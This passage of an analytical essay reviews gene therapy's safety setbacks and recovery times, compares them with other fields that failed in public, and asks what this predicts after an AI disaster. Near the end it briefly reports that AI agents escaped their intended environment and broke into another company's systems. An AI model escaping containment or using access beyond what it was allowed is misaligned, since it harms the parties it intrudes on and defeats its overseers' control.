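As companies gave AAV to more patients at high doses, the immune reactions returned. In 2020 and 2021, four patients died in a trial by a subsidiary of the drug company Astellas, which was testing an AAV treatment for a neuromuscular disease. Another patient died in a heart disease study by the gene-editing company Intellia.

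In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping it. Sarepta refused, then gave in a few days later. Within two weeks of its request, the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, which neither teenager could. In November it limited the approval to these patients and added its strongest type of warning.

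A death in China was more like Gelsinger's. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a genetic mutation that affected her development received an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital. She died days later of a severe immune reaction linked to the treatment, according to an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch summarized in The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). Like Gelsinger, she did not have an immediately life-threatening illness. The lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, left her out of a paper in *Nature* about the work.

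The trial went ahead under a Chinese rule that lets hospitals run early studies without approval from national regulators. The hospital paid a modest fine to a local authority, and the public heard nothing until July 2026. Qiu lost his job that November, after a government inquiry (CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*). The death could hardly have slowed the field for 16 months, because almost nobody knew about it.

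After the investigation appeared, HuidaGene disclosed that a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had also died in a Chinese gene-editing trial, probably because of the treatment. Cara (2026) reports in *After 2 Deaths and Reports of Brain Tumors* that China has signaled it will tighten its rules for such trials. As recently as that June, some American lawmakers had wanted to copy parts of the Chinese system to speed up research in the United States.

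### Tumors after Zolgensma

A small share of AAV's DNA gets into the chromosomes. Researchers described tumors in mice after AAV gene therapy as early as 2001. In May 2026 the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that a boy had developed a brain tumor four years after AAV treatment and that the vector had probably fueled it. Surgeons removed the tumor, and he appeared to be doing well.

On November 5, 2026, Novartis, which makes Zolgensma, disclosed that nine patients had developed tumors after treatment. Patient organizations had already begun to circulate reports of the cases (Gardner, 2026, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*). Novartis said it had told health authorities about each case as it arose.

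The next day the FDA (2026) announced an investigation. Three of the tumors involved *GLI1*, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. In two of them, laboratory tests showed that a piece of the vector had landed in or just before *GLI1*. That piece contained the vector's promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. The FDA considers these two cases confirmed insertional mutagenesis, as in the Paris and London leukemias. It does not yet know what activated *GLI1* in the third, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026).

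Nobody yet knows how large the risk is. Nine tumors among more than 6,000 patients is about one in 700, far below the six leukemias among 20 children with X-SCID. Cathomen (2026), in the German expert commentary *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*, warns against treating the Zolgensma figure as a rate. Some of the tumors may have nothing to do with the treatment, doctors have followed patients for different lengths of time, and laboratories have not finished analyzing the tumors. The figure could also rise, since the last of the X-SCID leukemias took 14 years to appear and Zolgensma has been on sale for only seven.

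The FDA's reaction was much milder than its clinical hold of January 2003. It said Zolgensma's benefits still outweighed its risks and left it on the market while it considered further action. It took the same view of Itvisma, a version for older patients that doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord. This is reasonable given the lower apparent risk and the severity of the disease. But children with spinal muscular atrophy now have other drugs, nusinersen and risdiplam, while many children with X-SCID in 2003 had no good alternative. As Cathomen argues, doctors must now weigh Zolgensma against those drugs as well as against the untreated disease.

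### New approvals and poor sales

The field kept producing treatments throughout. By mid-2026 the FDA had approved a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, including Casgevy, the first CRISPR medicine, which treats sickle cell disease. It had also approved Regeneron's treatment for hearing loss.

In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had designed a gene-editing treatment for a single baby within months, and that it seemed safe and appeared to be working. Like Gelsinger, the baby had an inherited disease that stops the body from clearing ammonia. The FDA has since set out ways to test such personalized treatments. On October 27, 2026, it proposed a "plug and play" approval framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). So American regulators were still trying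 to make approval easier three months after the girl's death in Shanghai became public. But according to BioPharma Dive, the agency delayed or rejected several treatments by going back on its earlier advice, even as it announced faster routes to approval.

Companies have still struggled. Investment in cell and gene therapy fell sharply in 2022, BioMarin withdrew its hemophilia treatment after slow sales, and Pfizer dropped its own in 2025, less than a year after US approval. *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders* had warned in 2021 that problems with funding, manufacturing and marketing could stall the field again.

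Poor sales explain these exits better than safety does. Glybera failed commercially although its trials had raised no serious safety concern. Many gene therapies cost more than a million dollars, and BioPharma Dive notes that only a few have sold well even where insurers pay. A treatment that each patient needs only once also runs out of buyers, which is a serious problem when a disease affects a few hundred people. The investment slump began three years before the Elevidys deaths, when rising interest rates were hurting biotechnology companies in general.

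Safety and sales are hard to separate completely. A patient with hemophilia can already control the disease with other drugs, so even a small or uncertain risk is a good reason to refuse an irreversible treatment. The Astellas trial deaths also came shortly before the slump and may have made investors more cautious.

None of the deaths since 2020 has stopped the field, although some stopped trials, and Sarepta lost part of its market because of the Elevidys deaths. Regulators can now weigh a death against the proven benefits of existing treatments, which they could not do in 1999. The Zolgensma tumors could still harm the field more than any of the deaths, because Zolgensma is one of its few widely used products and many other treatments rely on AAV. A month after the announcement, it is too early to tell whether investors or families will turn away from it.

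## What the timeline predicts for another field

According to Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026), the chill after Gelsinger's death lasted nearly a decade. That estimate is about right by one measure of recovery but too short by the others.

| Sign of recovery | Years after Gelsinger's death (September 1999) | Years after the first leukemia case (August 2002) |
|---|---|---|
| New trials pass their 1999 peak (2008) | 9 | 6 |
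| Europe approves Glybera (2012) | 13 | 10 |
| The US approves Luxturna (2017) | 18 | 15 |
| The US approves Zolgensma (2019) | 20 | 17 |

Gene therapy took between nine and almost twenty years to recover after Gelsinger's death, depending on how recovery is measured. Counting from the leukemias instead shortens each figure by about three years, so the measure matters much more than the starting point. The figures for trials are probably too high, because the field seems to have come close to its old peak some years before 2008.

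Approval dates exaggerate the delay because a new treatment takes years to develop even when nothing goes wrong. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains that in many diseases the outcomes that matter, such as disability or death, take a long time to appear. In 1999 the AAV vectors used in all three of these products had barely reached patients. According to Science News, Samulski's work on them came out only in 1996, and when Gelsinger died, Katherine High's group at the University of Pennsylvania had tested an AAV treatment for hemophilia in mice and dogs and was ready to try it in people.

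Luxturna took nine years to get from its first results in patients, in 2008, to approval. If an AAV treatment had produced equally good results in 2001 and then moved at the same speed, it would have reached the market in 2010, two years before Glybera and seven before Luxturna. By this rough calculation, the failures may have delayed the field by two to seven years rather than 13 to 18. The estimate could be too low, since caution after the failures may have slowed Luxturna too. It could also be too high, since immune reactions stopped an early hemophilia trial and good results in 2001 were never likely.

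Neither column of the table measures how long a field takes to recover from a single conspicuous failure. The number of new trials held steady in 2000 and 2001, so gene therapy may have been recovering from Gelsinger's death when the leukemias appeared, and nobody can know how that recovery would have gone without them. A count that starts with the leukemias in 2002 doesn't isolate one failure either, because by then the field already had stricter rules and a poor reputation.

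### Other fields that failed in public

One ambiguous case is a poor basis for a forecast, so forecasters look for a base rate. This is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation can better estimate the time it will take by asking how long other people's renovations took than by adding up the time for each step in their own plan.

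The hard part is deciding which cases are similar to gene therapy. Medical technologies that harmed patients resemble it, but few are well documented. Adding every technology that had a famous disaster gives a larger set, but some of them, such as nuclear reactors, have little in common with gene therapy.

Monoclonal antibodies are the closest match. The early ones came from mice, and patients' immune systems often rejected them. Kapoor and Klueter report that 15 of the 16 major candidates had failed in trials by the start of the 1990s. European regulators approved Centoxin, Centocor's antibody for sepsis, in 1991. The FDA refused to approve it the next year, and by the end of 1992 Centocor had to withdraw it in Europe because some groups of patients were dying at unexpectedly high rates.

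Antibody patenting in the next three years fell to 0.76 times its previous rate, compared with 0.89 times for gene therapy. But in 1994 American and European regulators approved another Centocor antibody, ReoPro, and about two decades later antibodies made up five of the world's ten best-selling drugs. In these two fields, at least, the size of the initial drop did not predict how long the recovery would take. Antibodies probably recovered faster because researchers were already developing better ones, with more human and less mouse protein. Kapoor and Klueter suggest this is why biotechnology companies, unlike the established drug companies, did not significantly reduce their antibody patenting.

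Antibodies had a second disaster in 2006, when six volunteers in a trial run by the startup TeGenero suffered multiple organ failure immediately after receiving its drug. Press coverage of antibodies turned very negative that year and recovered the next. By then many patients were taking antibody drugs that worked, so the trial was evidence against one drug and one company's preparations. Kapoor and Klueter don't count it as a setback for the field, and cite the quick return of positive coverage as confirmation. Using that reasoning to build a base rate is risky, because if a quick recovery shows that an event wasn't a real setback, real setbacks will always seem to have slow recoveries.

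The maker of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield withdrew it in 1999, the year Gelsinger died, because a small number of infants had developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea and was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, so the need for a vaccine was still strong. The FDA approved a successor, RotaTeq, in 2006. Merck had been developing RotaTeq before the withdrawal and spent much of the wait on a trial of about 70,000 infants, which had to be that large to detect such a rare side effect.

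Spaceflight recovered even faster. In January 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal, and NASA landed people on the Moon two and a half years later. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, attributes the quick recovery to how close the spacecraft was to working. The engineers understood every part, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and change the design.

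American nuclear power is the usual example of a field that did not recover. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and US regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that links the accident to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that utilities had already canceled many planned plants and that safety rules were already becoming stricter, so the accident can't have caused all of that decline. Gene therapy was also in trouble before Gelsinger's death, when Orkin and Motulsky reported on it in 1995.

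Some fields never recovered. According to AI Impacts, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and a de facto EU moratorium was still in place in 2023. Activists used mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved a modified crop, so a field can evidently suffer for a failure that wasn't its own. Airships never recovered either. In *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, Landymore quotes the AI professor Michael Wooldridge, who calls the airship "a dead technology from that point on" after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. But airplanes were about to take over its routes anyway.

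### How much eight cases can support

| Field | Failure | Sign of recovery | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | TeGenero trial, 2006 | Press tone improves, 2007 | 1 |
| Antibodies | Failed trials, 1989–1992 | ReoPro, 1994 | 2 |
| Crewed spaceflight | Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Moon landing, 1969 | 2 |
| Rotavirus vaccines | RotaShield withdrawal, 1999 | RotaTeq, 2006 | 6 |
| Gene therapy | Death in 1999, leukemias from 2002 | Trials in 2008, or approvals in 2012–2019 | 9–20 |
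| US nuclear power | Three Mile Island, 1979 | New reactors approved, 2012 | 33 |
| Modified crops in the EU | Backlash from 1996 | None by 2023 | – |
| Airships | Hindenburg fire, 1937 | None | – |

Suppose that these eight cases were a fair sample and that the next field to fail was no different in kind. Its recovery time would then be equally likely to land in any of nine places in the ranking, from shorter than all eight to longer than all eight. With *n* past cases, this gives

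chance of taking longer than the *k*th shortest = (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1)

US nuclear power is sixth of the eight, so the next field would have a 3 in 9 chance of taking more than 33 years or never recovering. It would have a 4 in 9 chance of recovering within about six years. That range is too wide to be much use to anyone making plans.

The prediction also depends heavily on which cases are in the table. If we drop airships and modified crops, the chance of taking more than 33 years falls from one in three to one in seven, and the chance of recovering within six years rises to four in seven. Studying only fields that revived skews the odds this way, and the mistake is easy to make, since gene therapy attracts attention as a precedent because it recovered. Kapoor and Klueter write that technologies commonly succeed after a setback, and give semiconductor lithography and biogas as examples.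 But few people write histories of technologies that disappeared, so the claim may partly reflect which histories exist.

Quick recoveries can also go unrecorded, which biases the result the other way. In 2017, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that antibodies had followed "a smooth trajectory of progress" since the 1990s, in contrast to gene therapy. Kapoor and Klueter did not treat the failures of 1989–1992 as a major setback until their 2020 paper, in which they thanked their editor and reviewers for a richer understanding of that history. If specialists can overlook a setback because the field recovered in two years, there are probably many more that nobody has listed. AI Impacts' list has a similar bias because it collects events that activists used to push for new policies.

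The table has other faults. Two of its rows come from the same field, and "recovery" means better press in one row and a Moon landing in another. It can't support an average, but it does suggest a pattern, with the quickest recoveries coming in fields that already had a working product or something close to one. Gene therapy had neither in 1999. Nuclear power is the obvious exception, because it didn't recover quickly even though reactors had been supplying electricity for two decades before Three Mile Island.

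### The argument about an AI disaster

Several writers have used cases like these to predict what would happen to AI. The most direct attempt is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author lc (2022). It argues mainly from Three Mile Island and doesn't mention Gelsinger.

The post answers the pessimistic argument that governments would do little after an AI disaster because they did little to prevent the next pandemic after Covid killed millions of people. lc replies that most people saw Covid as a natural event, so there was no company to blame and punish. Three Mile Island didn't conclusively kill anyone, but people could blame its owner and the nuclear industry, and the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. If the public could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, lc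 expects a near shutdown of AI research. The response might be as clumsy as the one to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it would be just as large.

lc thinks a ban would not need to cover the whole world, because most of the leading researchers lived in the United States and Britain, and those who moved abroad would lose funding from companies like Google. As a milder option, lc imagines something like the FDA's approval process for AI companies.

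In the comments, Rob Bensinger objected that the title was too confident, since a disaster could plausibly delay advanced AI or bring it closer. Another user, Bucky, noted that the United States could prevent American meltdowns by acting alone, and that the anti-nuclear movement was already strong in 1979. Bucky expected strict rules after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely.

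TekhneMakre questioned whether a ban could work. Uranium is rare and detectable, but anyone can order computer chips, code is easy to copy, and a laboratory can describe its work as something else. TekhneMakre conceded that breaking up the best-known laboratories might temporarily slow progress. Another commenter said regulation would work much better if advanced AI needed specialized hardware that only large corporations could afford. So far the most capable models have needed enormous data centers, which supports lc's position on this point.

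Blame may also be less clear than lc assumes. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts still divided a year later over whether an AI, human hackers or an accident was responsible. If Anyone Builds It adds that people could draw the wrong lesson even from an undisputed AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The book's precedent is gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Some scientists suspect that Covid escaped from a laboratory, but gain-of-function research was still largely unhindered worldwide in August 2025.

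Some people in the industry apparently share lc's expectation. According to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that some AI executives see a Chernobyl-scale disaster as possibly the best case, because it might finally lead governments to regulate.

These predictions have already had a small test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models. In September 2026, the Trump administration was still largely resisting binding rules, and the Treasury argued that the United States can't pause because China won't. This fits Bucky's prediction, but it is little evidence for or against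 lc's, which concerned a catastrophe.

### What carries over from gene therapy

After Gelsinger's death, listed companies and organizations in countries where capital moves easily cut back most on gene therapy. AI companies depend heavily on investors, and AI development is concentrated in the United States, where capital moves easily. A frightening failure could therefore reduce spending on AI quickly, even without a new law. The money could return just as fast, because listed companies also tended to invest more than others while a technology was doing well.

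Public research helped keep gene therapy going while companies retreated, but it would probably do less for AI. Quartz reports that Paul Berg, a pioneer of genetic engineering, contrasted his field in the 1970s, when most of its scientists worked in public institutions, with AI, where most work for private companies. Universities could keep studying AI after a crash, but few could pay to train the largest models.

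The biggest difference is that AI already has products. In 1999 nobody could buy a gene therapy, so stopping the trials took nothing away from anyone except the participants. More than a billion people use AI, and its makers earn large revenues. In this respect AI looks more like antibodies at the time of the TeGenero trial, or gene therapy since 2020.

Nuclear power shows the limit of that protection. Most American reactors kept running after 1979, but utilities stopped ordering new ones. After an AI disaster, people could likewise keep using existing models while governments or investors blocked the training of more powerful ones. It may also matter whether the victims had agreed to the risk. Gelsinger and the French children's parents had agreed to an experiment, although Gelsinger had not been given all the facts, whereas people living near a reactor had not agreed to the risk at all.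 An AI disaster would probably also harm people who had not agreed to it, which makes the nuclear case more relevant than the medical ones.

AI also differs from gene therapy in how well researchers can diagnose a failure. Researchers traced the French leukemias to a particular stretch of the vector and removed it. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies can't do the same because nobody understands their models in such detail, so they retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare. If that remains true, a government that required a proven fix before work resumed could keep AI research stopped for a long time. Without that requirement, spending might recover within months while the original fault remained.

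The length of gene therapy's setback is the part of its history least likely to carry over to another field. Luxturna took roughly nine years to get from its first results to approval, so gene therapy's lost decade was about as long as one product's development. AI companies release new models every few months, and their tests don't have to wait for a disease to progress. Unless governments impose something like clinical trials on AI, as lc imagines, a collapse and a recovery could both happen much faster than in gene therapy.
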